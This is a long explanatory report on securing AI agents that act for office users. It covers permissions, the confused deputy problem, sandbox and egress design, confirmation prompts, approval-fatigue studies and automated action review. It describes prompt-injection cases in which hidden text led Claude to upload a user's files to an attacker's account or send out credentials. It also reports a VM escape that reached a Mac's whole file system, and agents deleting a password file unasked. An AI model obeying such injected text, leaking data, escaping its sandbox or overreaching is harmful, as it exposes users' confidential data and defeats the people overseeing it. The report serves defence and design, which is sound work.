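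Microsoft provides two main remedies, and PromptArmor recommends both. Restricted Access Control limits a SharePoint site to a chosen group, which corrects the oversharing itself. Restricted Content Discovery leaves people's permissions unchanged but keeps the site out of organisation-wide search and Copilot's sources. The office manager could then still open the redundancy list if she had a link to it, but Copilot Cowork shouldn't find it for her. This sensible fix works by dropping the idea that the agent should reach everything its user can.

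### Copilot connector write actions

Until recently, this mostly concerned reading data. In April 2026, Microsoft's *Connectors overview* described its federated connectors, which fetch live data from outside services through MCP, as read-only. But in May, *(Co)work in Progress* (ilyagrebnov, 2026), Microsoft's release blog for Cowork, mentioned a "read & write" marking for connectors in Cowork plugins.

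On 9 November 2026, Microsoft announced that connector write actions were generally available in both Copilot Chat and Cowork. According to Microsoft's *Turn Copilot insights into action with connector write capabilities* (2026), Copilot can now create, update or delete information in connected applications, and hundreds of connectors are available. Heil adds that the available actions depend on which write tools each connector's publisher includes. In one of Microsoft's examples, Copilot reads a meeting transcript and creates a work item in Jira, a project tracker, for each feature the team agreed on. In another, it turns approved rows in an Excel workbook into records in an accounting system.

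That second example is close to the invoice job, and it changes what the office manager should check. In June, Copilot Cowork couldn't delete a file in OneDrive, but since November it has been able to delete records in another company's service if the connector has a tool for it and her login there allows it.

By default, Copilot asks before it creates, updates or deletes anything. A card names the tool and the connector and shows the details Copilot is about to send. The user can allow the action once or choose "Always allow", after which Copilot stops asking for that tool. Read tools are set to "Always allow" by default.

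The office manager's choice therefore applies to a whole tool, which is as coarse a unit as a scope. If she always allows the tool that creates accounting records, her choice covers any record, for any amount, in any later task. Heil found no documented setting that lets an administrator remove the "Always allow" option. If the publisher adds or changes a write tool, that tool requires new approval, so an old choice doesn't automatically cover a new operation.

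Heil also reports that the write tools come with the connector, so nobody enables them separately. Administrators can block tools, though, and each user has to sign in to the outside service personally. He therefore concludes that least privilege inside Jira, Notion or the customer database becomes the most important control on write access. For the office manager, that could mean asking whoever runs the accounting service for a second, view-only login and connecting Copilot with it. The service would then reject any attempt to change an amount, even if she had clicked "Always allow".

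### The confused deputy

All these checks establish whether the user's account may perform an operation, but not who wanted it done. Computer scientists have known this weakness for decades as the confused deputy problem. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a short paper about an incident at Tymshare, which rented out time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers could use a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the computer can run. A customer could name a file for the compiler to write debugging information to. The compiler also kept statistics on use of the programming language, in a file in its own directory, SYSX. To let it update this file, Tymshare had given it permission to write anywhere in SYSX, which also held the company's billing records.

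One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging information. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system checked its licence and allowed it, and the debugging information overwrote the billing records. The customer had no right to touch that file, but the compiler used its own right on the customer's behalf, even though nothing in its code went wrong.

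Hardy shows that the obvious fixes don't work well. The compiler couldn't refuse to write in other directories, because customers had good reasons to send their output there. It couldn't refuse to write in SYSX either, since some people might have legitimate access to it. A rule protecting only the billing file would leave every other sensitive file exposed, and someone would have to add a rule for each new one.

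Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It had the licence for writing its statistics and the customer's rights for writing the debugging output, but it couldn't tell the operating system which to apply. Tymshare first added a command for choosing between them. That would have stopped the overwriting, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority, and more than just files needed protection.

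His preferred solution is the *capability*, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a resource and proves that the holder may use it. The compiler would hold one ticket for the statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a ticket for the output file. Customers have no ticket for the billing records, so they couldn't make the compiler write to them, even if they knew the file's name.

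An agent that follows hidden text in an invoice is misused in the same way as the compiler. The supplier who wrote the text can't search the office manager's mailbox directly, but the text can get the agent to do it. The mail service receives a valid token with the agent's request and returns the results. As at Tymshare, the system checks whether the program may carry out the operation, but not whose purpose the operation serves.

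However, the authority comes from a different place. At Tymshare, the program had a right that the person running it lacked. In this case, the office manager runs the agent and the rights are hers, while the attacker doesn't run the agent and has no rights to lend it. Tymshare's first repair would be useless here, because the agent could truthfully declare with every request that it was acting on the office manager's authority, whether it was following her instruction or the hidden one.

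An agent with its own accounts is closer to Hardy's original case. Suppose Claude Tag can query a company database that some members of a Slack channel can't open. One of those members could ask it a question and get an answer from that database, unless whoever set up the access limited it to what everyone in the channel may read. A separate identity for the agent makes it clearer which program acted, but it can bring back the two sources of authority that caused the problem at Tymshare.

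A model that obeys instructions in an invoice also mistakes part of the material it is working on for a request. Hardy's compiler made no such mistake, because the customer gave it a file name where one belonged and it handled it as a file name. Better bookkeeping about authority wouldn't correct the model's mistake, though it could limit the consequences. Hardy's pattern doesn't apply when an agent overreaches, for example by "correcting" the accounts on its own initiative, because the agent isn't serving anybody else.

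His remedy partly applies to these agents. When the office manager attaches a folder that holds only the 38 invoices, she identifies the files and authorises their use in one act, much as a capability does. A hidden instruction can name a payroll file elsewhere on her laptop, but the folder grant doesn't let the agent open it. Her mailbox connector works more like the compiler's licence. It covers the whole mailbox, and the model chooses individual messages based on text that may include an attacker's. Even a capability limited to the team's chat channel would leave the agent free to post the wrong thing there.

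## Isolation: what a sandbox limits and what it leaves open

When the office manager attaches a folder of 38 invoices, software has to keep Claude out of the rest of her laptop. She can't rely on the model for this, because it may be following instructions hidden in one of the invoices. A sandbox sets the limit from outside the model, so it should hold whatever the model does. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), a post about Claude Code, describes two such limits, one on files and one on the network. If the file limit fails, code can read the whole laptop but can't send anything out, and if the network limit fails instead, the code can leak only the invoices.

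### Virtual machines and containers

A virtual machine has its own kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls what each program may open or contact. It also has its own file system and its own list of running programs. Software on the real computer, called the hypervisor, keeps the virtual machine separate from that computer. If code in the virtual machine lists files, it gets the virtual machine's files, and it can't open a file on the real computer unless somebody has shared it.

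A container is lighter and gives programs their own view of files and processes, but they normally share a kernel with the machine underneath, so a flaw in that kernel is more dangerous. *How we contain Claude across products*, an Anthropic engineering post from May 2026, describes the container that runs code for Claude chat. It uses gVisor, a layer that handles most of the code's requests before they reach the shared kernel. On a server, the container mainly protects Anthropic's own systems and isolates customers from one another. Anthropic's help page says Cowork's cloud sessions run in an isolated, temporary environment but doesn't name the technology.

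Anthropic chose a full virtual machine for Cowork's local sessions because it wanted a limit that didn't depend on an office manager judging commands. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside it could grant an exception.

In that version, Cowork didn't work at all if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine so that Claude could still respond and help with the error. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some of them had to reach databases on the user's computer. Anthropic judged that moving the loop had little effect on security, since the virtual machine still confined the code that Claude wrote. But the agent's other operations now depend on other checks, such as the desktop app's check on which folder a file is in.

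Isolation also kept customers' own security software from monitoring what happened inside the virtual machine. This software, which companies run on their computers to spot suspicious activity, could detect only that the virtual machine was running. By November, Anthropic was testing a way for administrators to run such software inside the virtual machine, but this doesn't cover cloud sessions.

### What a mounted folder lets through

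Claude could not check invoices from inside a completely closed virtual machine, so Cowork *mounts* the attached folder, which makes it appear inside the virtual machine as though it were stored there. The files are still the real ones, so if Claude's code overwrites the twelfth invoice in the virtual machine, it overwrites the invoice on the laptop.

Anthropic's May post lists three kinds of mount: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The invoice job needs only a read-only mount, but attaching a folder in the ordinary way also lets Claude change its contents. Anthropic aimed to ensure that a compromised Claude could damage only the attached folder, at least until the user added connectors.

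### How an egress allowlist works

Egress control is the part of the sandbox that restricts network access. Code in the sandbox can't contact the internet directly, so its requests go through a *proxy*, a program that forwards traffic. The proxy reads the domain name in each request, such as api.anthropic.com, and forwards the request only if the name is on an allowlist. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that checks only the domain name can't read the data it forwards.

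Organisations can set the level of network access and add their own domains. Changes apply only to new sessions, so tighter rules do not affect tasks that are already running.

An internal exercise in February 2026 shows why Anthropic puts so much weight on this control. A researcher at the company tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like a routine request from a colleague. The prompt's setup steps included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, there was nothing unusual for the model-based defences to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and egress could have stopped the theft. The post doesn't report whether the test was repeated with those limits in place, but the reasoning is sound as long as the attacker can't make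 use of any address on the allowlist.

### What the agent does outside the sandbox

The statement "Cowork runs in a sandbox" applies to the code Claude runs, though it is easily misread as applying to Claude itself. Anthropic writes, "Isolation limits where Claude's code runs. It doesn't limit what Claude reads or does."

Suppose an invoice contains hidden instructions for Claude to send the company's price list to an outsider. If Claude writes a program to upload the list to an unknown server, the proxy blocks the upload. If Claude uses the mail connector's send tool instead, the request doesn't pass through the sandbox, and the list goes out as an ordinary email unless another check stops the call.

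According to Anthropic's documentation, the network egress settings don't apply to web fetch, web search or MCP tools, including Claude in Chrome. The documentation doesn't list the built-in browser, but that browser's traffic comes from the user's computer, so a proxy in the sandbox can't filter it. The same is true of traffic from applications that Claude operates on the screen.

| Route outside the allowlist | What could leave by it | What limits it instead |
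|---|---|---|
| Web fetch | Data written into a web address | Claude can fetch only search results and addresses the user has shared |
| Web search | The words of the query | An organisation's owner can turn it off |
| Connectors | Anything a write tool can send | The token's scopes, the user's own rights, and the settings for each tool |
| Claude in Chrome and the built-in browser | Anything Claude enters on a page | Site approvals, a blocklist and automated checks |
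| Computer use | Anything the application can send | Approval of each application and a blocklist |

A web address can carry data, because the site's owner sees every address that visitors request. If Claude could fetch any address, an attacker could use hidden text to make it add a customer's name to the end of the attacker's address and fetch the page. Restricting web fetch to addresses from search results and from the user makes this much harder.

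An administrator who cuts off all network access for Claude's code therefore leaves these other routes open. Each has its own switch or approvals, usually on a different settings page.

### Why computer use has no sandbox

If Claude has to operate the accounts program on the screen, it needs the office manager's own copy, with her data in it, and a sandbox would block that access. A maker could give Claude a separate desktop inside a virtual machine, but somebody would have to install the accounts program there, sign in and copy the data across. Claude would then have much the same access to the accounts, though not to the rest of her laptop.

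So Claude works on her real screen. The accounts program treats Claude's clicks as hers and opens files with her rights, so Cowork's folder limits don't apply. Running the session in the cloud doesn't change this, because the clicks still happen on her laptop. Anthropic advises starting with low-stakes tasks and watching what Claude does, but watching takes up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

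### The January 2026 file theft

Two days after Cowork's launch, PromptArmor showed that data could also leave through a destination on the allowlist. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user attaches a folder of confidential property files and then uploads a Word document of the kind people share on online forums. The document poses as a skill for analysing property but contains instructions in text too small and pale to see. When the user asks Claude to apply the skill, Claude runs code that uploads a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account. The attacker can then ask Claude questions about the estimate, which includes financial figures and parts of social security numbers.

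Cowork never asked the user to confirm anything. This was consistent with the design, since a strong boundary allows code to run without constant approvals, as Anthropic argues in its May post. But without a confirmation step, the user had no chance to catch the upload when the boundary had a gap.

PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.5, which PromptArmor describes as more resistant, failed in a different test. In that test, someone building an AI tool uploaded a malicious integration guide and lost customer records. The set-ups differed and PromptArmor gives no success rates, so the tests show that both models could fail but not how often. Later models resist prompt injection better. On one benchmark, Anthropic reports that attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% when attackers could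 adapt and try 100 times.

The virtual machine itself worked as designed. Claude's code stayed inside it and read only files the user had shared. The upload went to api.anthropic.com, which had to be on the allowlist because Cowork can't run without it. The proxy checked the address but not whose account would receive the file, and anyone can open an Anthropic account. Whoever drew up the list had assumed that an Anthropic address was a safe destination.

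Anthropic now describes an entry on an allowlist as a "capability grant", because it permits everything the code can do at that address. The term is looser here than in Hardy's paper, where a capability identifies one particular resource. The same problem arises with any service that lets strangers open accounts. If the office manager's company adds a file-sharing site so that Claude's code can download price lists, the code may also be able to upload the company's files to a stranger's account there.

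The weakness was older than Cowork. According to PromptArmor, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found it in Claude chat and reported it to Anthropic, which acknowledged the problem but didn't fix it. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* repeated this as an allegation and asked whether security had received enough attention in a product that Anthropic said it had built in about a week and a half. On 16 January, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine.

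By May, Anthropic had confirmed how the attack worked and said it had fixed the problem. A proxy inside the virtual machine now intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and checks the request as well as the address. It forwards only requests that carry the token issued to that session, so an upload with an attacker's key fails. Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because it can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other API programs on its servers.

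According to Anthropic, the January route is closed in local sessions. The May post came out before Cowork had cloud sessions, so it doesn't establish whether they have the same protection. The fix also covers only Anthropic's own address, so someone still has to check who else could have an account at the other domains on the list.

### The July 2026 escape on the Mac

In January the file limit held and the network limit failed. In July, researchers at Accomplish AI reported the reverse problem, which they named SharedRoot (The Hacker News, *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM*, 2026). They attached a folder to a new local session on a Mac and sent Claude one short message. Claude then read and wrote files far outside the folder, and Cowork never asked for permission. Claude could reach everything the user's account could open, including stored passwords and keys for other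 systems.

According to the researchers, Cowork had mounted the Mac's whole file system in the virtual machine with write access. Only the virtual machine's administrator account, root, could see that mount, and Claude's code ran under an ordinary account. A flaw in the Linux kernel inside the virtual machine let the code become root and so reach the mount. The hypervisor worked correctly throughout, since Cowork had configured it to share the whole file system.

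This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's May post, which said that the virtual machine in the first version of Cowork could access only the user's chosen folder and Claude's settings folder. Anthropic also said that two of the six main isolation mechanisms would still work if the agent gained root access. If Accomplish AI is right, the restriction to attached folders was not one of the two, at least in the version it tested. The fix for the January attack may have a similar weakness, because code with full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with a proxy that runs inside it.

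The researchers sent the message themselves, so the demonstration doesn't show how easily hidden text in a document could get Claude to do the same. SOCRadar, a security company, noted that the result shows the attack works in at least one configuration, but doesn't show that any real attacker has used it. The figure of about 500,000 affected users comes from the researchers themselves.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and issued no fix, according to The Hacker News. SOCRadar adds that Anthropic treated the researchers' recommendations as extra hardening. The decision is understandable, because an attacker would first have to gain control of the agent and then find a kernel flaw that still worked. But the first condition is a weak reason to dismiss the finding, because Anthropic built the virtual machine for cases where the agent has been taken over.

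TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* reported that the kernel flaw was fixed in mid-June. That fix removes only one way of becoming root, though some coverage calls the problem patched. Oren Yomtov, the lead researcher, argued that similar flaws appear so regularly that Cowork could never keep up by patching them one by one. His company wanted Anthropic to mount only the folders the user had attached, or at least to make the larger mount read-only. The first remedy is much better, because a read-only mount would still let the code read every file on the Mac.

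The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reported that researchers had also got around the sandboxes of three coding agents that same month, Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI, without breaking the sandboxes themselves. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) described a separate way past Cowork's limits on Windows. Anthropic said this was not a vulnerability because the attacker must already be running code on the computer.

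For most users, Claude's code does now run in the cloud. In a cloud session, the code doesn't run on the Mac and the Mac's file system isn't mounted, so the July route doesn't exist. On the individual plans, only older tasks that still run on users' own computers could be exposed.

Cloud sessions are on by default for Team plans, but an owner can turn them off. On Enterprise plans they are off until an owner turns them on, according to Anthropic, and they aren't available to organisations that use its local configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Organisations with the strictest data rules are therefore among the most likely to still run Cowork in a virtual machine on employees' computers. Whether their Macs are still exposed depends on whether Anthropic has since updated the kernel and narrowed the mount. An Enterprise owner who doesn't want to rely on those changes can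 switch to cloud sessions, but then Anthropic's servers process every local file that Claude opens.

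## Asking the user: confirmation steps and how well people review them

An agent can stay within its scopes, folder limits and egress rules and still post a message that the office manager didn't want in that channel. The makers therefore have their agents ask her before taking some actions.

A user's click on "Allow" counts as consent only if she sees the action the agent will really carry out, including its content and recipient, and understands its effect. She also has to be able to refuse without losing the rest of the task. If she expects to lose an hour's work by refusing, she has a reason to click "Allow" regardless of what the action is.

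Understanding the effect is the hardest condition to meet. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the invoice job. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and ask permission to send it to the auditor. The user allows that tool and that recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The prompt is accurate, but it omits that the file contains the raw rows, and the user would refuse if she knew that.

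### Claude's modes and tool settings in November 2026

Two settings together determine whether Claude asks before it uses a connector. The user picks a mode in the message box and can change it at any time. She also chooses a setting for each connector tool, or for a group of tools. This is how they combined in November 2026, according to Anthropic:

| Tool setting | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
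|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs with no prompt and no automated check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive; then the check reviews it or Claude asks | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks | Runs, unless the automated check flags the action as risky | Runs |
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Blocked | Denied | Denied | Denied |

Only Manual mode always asks the user before running a tool marked "Needs approval". In Auto mode, a model reviews the action instead and allows or blocks it. If the action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or asks the user, and after repeated blocks it goes back to asking about each step. In Skip mode, the tool simply runs.

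"Always allow" can also mislead users, because in Auto mode it removes the automated check as well as the prompt. An office manager who chooses it for Slack's posting tool to reduce clicks loses that check and avoids very few clicks, since Auto mode would rarely have asked her anyway.

In late November, Anthropic was making Auto the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Enterprise users started in Manual, except in the Chrome side panel. Administrators on Team and Enterprise plans can block Auto mode, and an organisation can require approval in each task for tools that write, even if the user has set them to "Always allow".

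The "Always ask" setting keeps the confirmation prompt for a chosen tool in all three modes. In November, Anthropic was still rolling it out, and research and Dispatch (another way of giving Claude tasks) didn't fully support it. The user's answer replaces the automated check for that tool, so nothing else reviews the action once she approves it. If she later picks "Always allow" for the tool, even on her phone, it overrides "Always ask". The setting covers only that tool, and another tool may reach the same data.

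For the invoice job, the office manager could work in Auto mode with Slack's posting tool on "Always ask". She could block the tools that send email or change accounting entries, and leave the read tools on "Needs approval". She would normally see only one prompt, for the Slack message she requested, because the automated check would review the connector reads. In Manual mode with the same settings, she would first have to approve 38 mailbox searches and 38 accounting lookups.

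### Labels that the connector's publisher supplies

One cell in the table depends on whether the connector's publisher has marked a tool as destructive. Anthropic also sorts a connector's tools into types, such as read-only and write/delete, so administrators can set permissions for a whole type at once. A wrong label can put a tool under the wrong rule. Suppose the accounting connector's publisher forgot to mark the tool that deletes entries, and the office manager had set that tool to "Always allow". In Auto mode, Claude could then delete an entry with no prompt and no check.

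A dishonest publisher could leave the mark off on purpose. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) points out that no central authority checks whether the names and descriptions of MCP tools match their effects.

An agent's maker could try to work out each tool's effects itself. Yan built a prototype in which a language model classified tools by their effects, using only their names, descriptions and inputs. On 100 tools it hadn't seen, the model agreed with human annotators about the main kind of action 90% of the time. Yan then simulated rules that forbade one kind of action, such as deleting. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Yan had deliberately chosen many ambiguous tools, which made the test harder than normal use, but none of the descriptions was written to deceive.

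### Deletion protection

The prompt that appears before Cowork permanently deletes a file doesn't depend on anyone's label. Anthropic's help pages don't make clear whether it still appears in Skip mode. The introductory page lists only "Always ask" tools as an exception to Skip. But the safety page describes the deletion prompt as a default right after discussing Auto and Skip, which suggests that it applies in both.

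The prompt has a gap for computer use, probably because the software can't tell which clicks delete something. It can recognise a file operation as a deletion and hold it back. But when Claude operates a program on the screen, it sends a click at some position, and a click on "Delete" is the same kind of call as a click on "Next". The office manager's one-time approval of the program covers both buttons.

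### Approvals in Copilot Cowork

Microsoft relies on confirmation more openly than Anthropic does. Microsoft's June 2026 reference page calls action approval Copilot Cowork's "primary safety mechanism". Before Copilot Cowork sends an email, posts in Teams or schedules a meeting, it shows the user a preview. Medium- and high-risk actions carry a risk-level indicator, and the button names the action, such as "Send" or "Post".

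Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*, updated in August 2026, has a longer list of actions that need approval, including payments, giving personal information to outside websites, deleting files, cancelling subscriptions, and submitting health or government forms. For some of these, Cowork hands control back to the user, who completes the step. By November, Microsoft had also listed sharing as an action that requires confirmation.

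The office manager may not know what a shell command does, but she can preview a message to her own team and notice a wrong figure or a wrong channel. She can also refuse safely, because "Cancel" skips only that action and Cowork carries on with the rest of the request, according to Microsoft's preview documentation from April 2026. However, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, observes that agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies a request, so she may have to refuse the same thing more than once.

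Microsoft's April documentation also describes two ways to answer several prompts with one click. "Approve All" approves every pending action, and "Don't ask again" approves similar actions for the rest of the conversation. If the office manager chooses "Don't ask again" on one email, Cowork can send a second email she has never seen. Microsoft therefore overstated its case in June when it said the approval system ensures "no irreversible action is taken without explicit human consent".

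Other makers offer the same compromise. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, the company's agent, Work, asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. Users can also click "Always allow", which applies for the rest of the session.

### How often people approve

The largest published figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not show carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless and a careful reviewer would have approved them too.

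Anthropic compares that figure with the rate at which users reject plans Claude presents for approval, which is 39%. The comparison isn't clean, since people may reject a plan simply because they would do the job another way, rather than because they think it's unsafe. But the rejection rate does show that people will read a dialog and push back when they have a view on the decision.

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions. About 62% of users had tried that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. As of June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic considers many of these rules broad enough to allow practically anything.

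*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking or had otherwise approved actions automatically. In 31, the confirmation prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A few reports fall into both groups.

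### The study of 1,053 paid testers

In the same post, Anthropic describes an experiment in which it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

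Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The check stopped 800 commands that the testers let through, while the testers stopped 6 that the check let through. Adding a human reviewer to the check would therefore have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, and 110 would still have passed both.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation, but Anthropic's post doesn't say whether the dangerous prompts appeared at random points, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The low early rate is more worrying than the decline, because it means that showing fewer prompts would not, by itself, have made the testers good reviewers.

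This study should be read with caution, partly because Anthropic sells the product and published the results to explain why it was changing the default. Testers worked in a borrowed environment, so they had nothing of their own to lose and could reasonably have assumed that nothing in it could be harmed. A programmer looking after her employer's database might read more closely. On the other hand, the dangerous command was obvious, and a real attacker would try to disguise it. The comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked every command would score 100%.

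In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) accepts that an automated check is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the check defeats prompt injection.

It's unclear how the result applies to office work. The office manager would probably do worse than the testers on a shell command and better on a message to her colleagues. But in Manual mode, with every connector tool in use set to "Needs approval", the prompt for that message would be her 77th, and by that point in a session the testers were letting through about 19 in 20 dangerous commands.

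### Fatigue, and prompts that leave out the effect

In Yan's preregistered experiment, which had no company funding, 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and trip planning. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people in one group had to allow or deny every action. They approved 96 of the 238 unrequested actions they saw, or 40.3%.

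Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Thirty people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and excluding that action lowers the rate to 32%. People who accepted the $12 travel insurance may have wanted it. The other approvals are harder to explain this way. Twelve of the 34 people let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and twelve let it read private messages.

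Fatigue is unlikely to be the main cause, because 18 prompts are not many. In a second group, an automated check handled the routine actions and cut the prompts to 10, yet participants still approved 46% of the unrequested actions. Participants in Yan's third group wrote their own standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When those rules later produced prompts about unrequested actions, participants approved two-thirds of those actions. All three groups rated their sense of control similarly high.

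If people approve too many requests even when they aren't tired, the information in the prompt may be part of the problem. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, in groups of 20 that each saw a different kind of prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which were malicious.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
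|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the auditor example, the last kind of prompt would tell the user that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from arranging them could be chance, because the groups were small. The two fullest prompts did equally badly on violations that depended on several linked steps, with volunteers approving 7 of 30 under each. Every second request these volunteers saw was also malicious, which would keep anyone alert, whereas the office manager might go months without seeing one.

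Better prompts also take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 77 prompts would take the office manager about 42 minutes, long enough that she may as well match the invoices herself. Full explanations are practical only if the agent rarely asks for confirmation.

Research on older permission dialogs found similar results. As Hossain and colleagues summarise, Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few people read or understood the permissions an Android app requested at installation. Böhme and Köpsell showed in 2010 that people accept a consent dialog out of habit when it resembles familiar ones. But Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that the effect of browser security warnings depends strongly on their design, so the habit isn't inevitable.

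Approving requests without reading them is usually called *approval fatigue*. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a reviewer who gets five requests a day can read each one, while a reviewer who gets five hundred starts approving them unread. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause it deliberately, or to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries. Makers could also misread repeated approvals, which *Let the Agent Do It?* warns may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. It suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo the action, which would help the office manager tell a request to save a draft from a request to send an email.

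*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 research papers and open-source systems and also examines commercial agents. It identifies the lack of alternatives as the underlying problem, since commercial agents tend to offer only constant requests or an AI-based check that the user can't always control. Anthropic's "Always ask" is a small step away from that choice because it reserves prompts for the few tools that matter most to the user.

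A company could also test its own reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether people still catch them, much as the researchers planted a dangerous command in the testers' sessions. The office manager's employer could put a wrong total in one month's summary before it goes to her for approval, as long as someone corrects the total before the summary reaches the team.

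### Advice to watch for suspicious actions

When Cowork launched, Anthropic told users on its help page to monitor Claude for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison objected that it wasn't fair to ask this of people who don't program. The advice was still on the page in November 2026.

By then, the page also had more practical guidance, which tells users not to expect to validate every command and to look instead for files or websites they never mentioned and for work beyond what they asked for. The office manager could notice Claude opening a payroll folder. She would have much more trouble noticing a mailbox search prompted by hidden text in an invoice, because the job already involves 38 mailbox searches. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 303 people that people are widely susceptible to deception by a compromised agent.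 It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and checks that take little effort, which is nearly the opposite of asking users to be generally watchful.

Microsoft, too, advises users to monitor the task closely and to pause it if Copilot visits unexpected sites or asks for unfamiliar approvals. But in its November guide to adopting Cowork, Microsoft also tells them "You can step away" while the agent works, and Anthropic also advertises that users can do this. Both companies hold the user responsible for what the agent does in the meantime. Anthropic's measurements, as reported in the Singapore document, suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Perhaps they learn to monitor the task instead of the approval prompts, which only works while they are watching.

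Anthropic recommends switching to Manual mode for sensitive accounts and for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending messages or making purchases. In its own experiment, though, people reviewing prompts did far worse than the automated check. The advice could still be right if someone who switches to Manual for a single risky task reads more carefully than someone who clicks through prompts all day, but the experiment didn't test that.

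## Automated review of actions, and judging what the user authorised

When the office manager reviews an action herself, she can compare it with what she had in mind. In Auto mode, an automated check replaces her review, and what she would have allowed has to be inferred from her request. People rarely state this when they delegate a task.

### What the agent can do, what the user authorised and what she wanted

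In the invoice job, what Claude can do, what the office manager authorised and what she wants can differ from one action to the next:

| Action | Can Claude do it? | Did she authorise it? | Does she want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post the summary in the team's channel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change £1,480 to £1,840 in the accounts | Yes, if the write tool is on | No | Perhaps, if the invoice is right |
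| Post the summary after a supplier's employee has joined the channel as a guest | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open a payroll file outside the attached folder | No | No | No |

Scopes, folder limits and blocked tools determine what Claude can do, and ordinary software can enforce them. What the user authorised depends on her words and on what a sensible colleague would take them to cover. Changing the accounts is overreach even if the new figure is correct. Even a perfect judge of authorisation would let Claude post where the supplier's employee can see it, because the user told it to post there.

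*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also treats overreach as a problem of authorisation. It counts an action as "overeager" if the prompt does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and the action either changes something or reads from a place the researchers had marked as sensitive. Opening last month's invoice unasked would usually not count as overeager, which seems right, since looking through files is part of the agent's job.

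In one of the paper's scenarios, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and one is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four coding agents in the test deleted the passwords.

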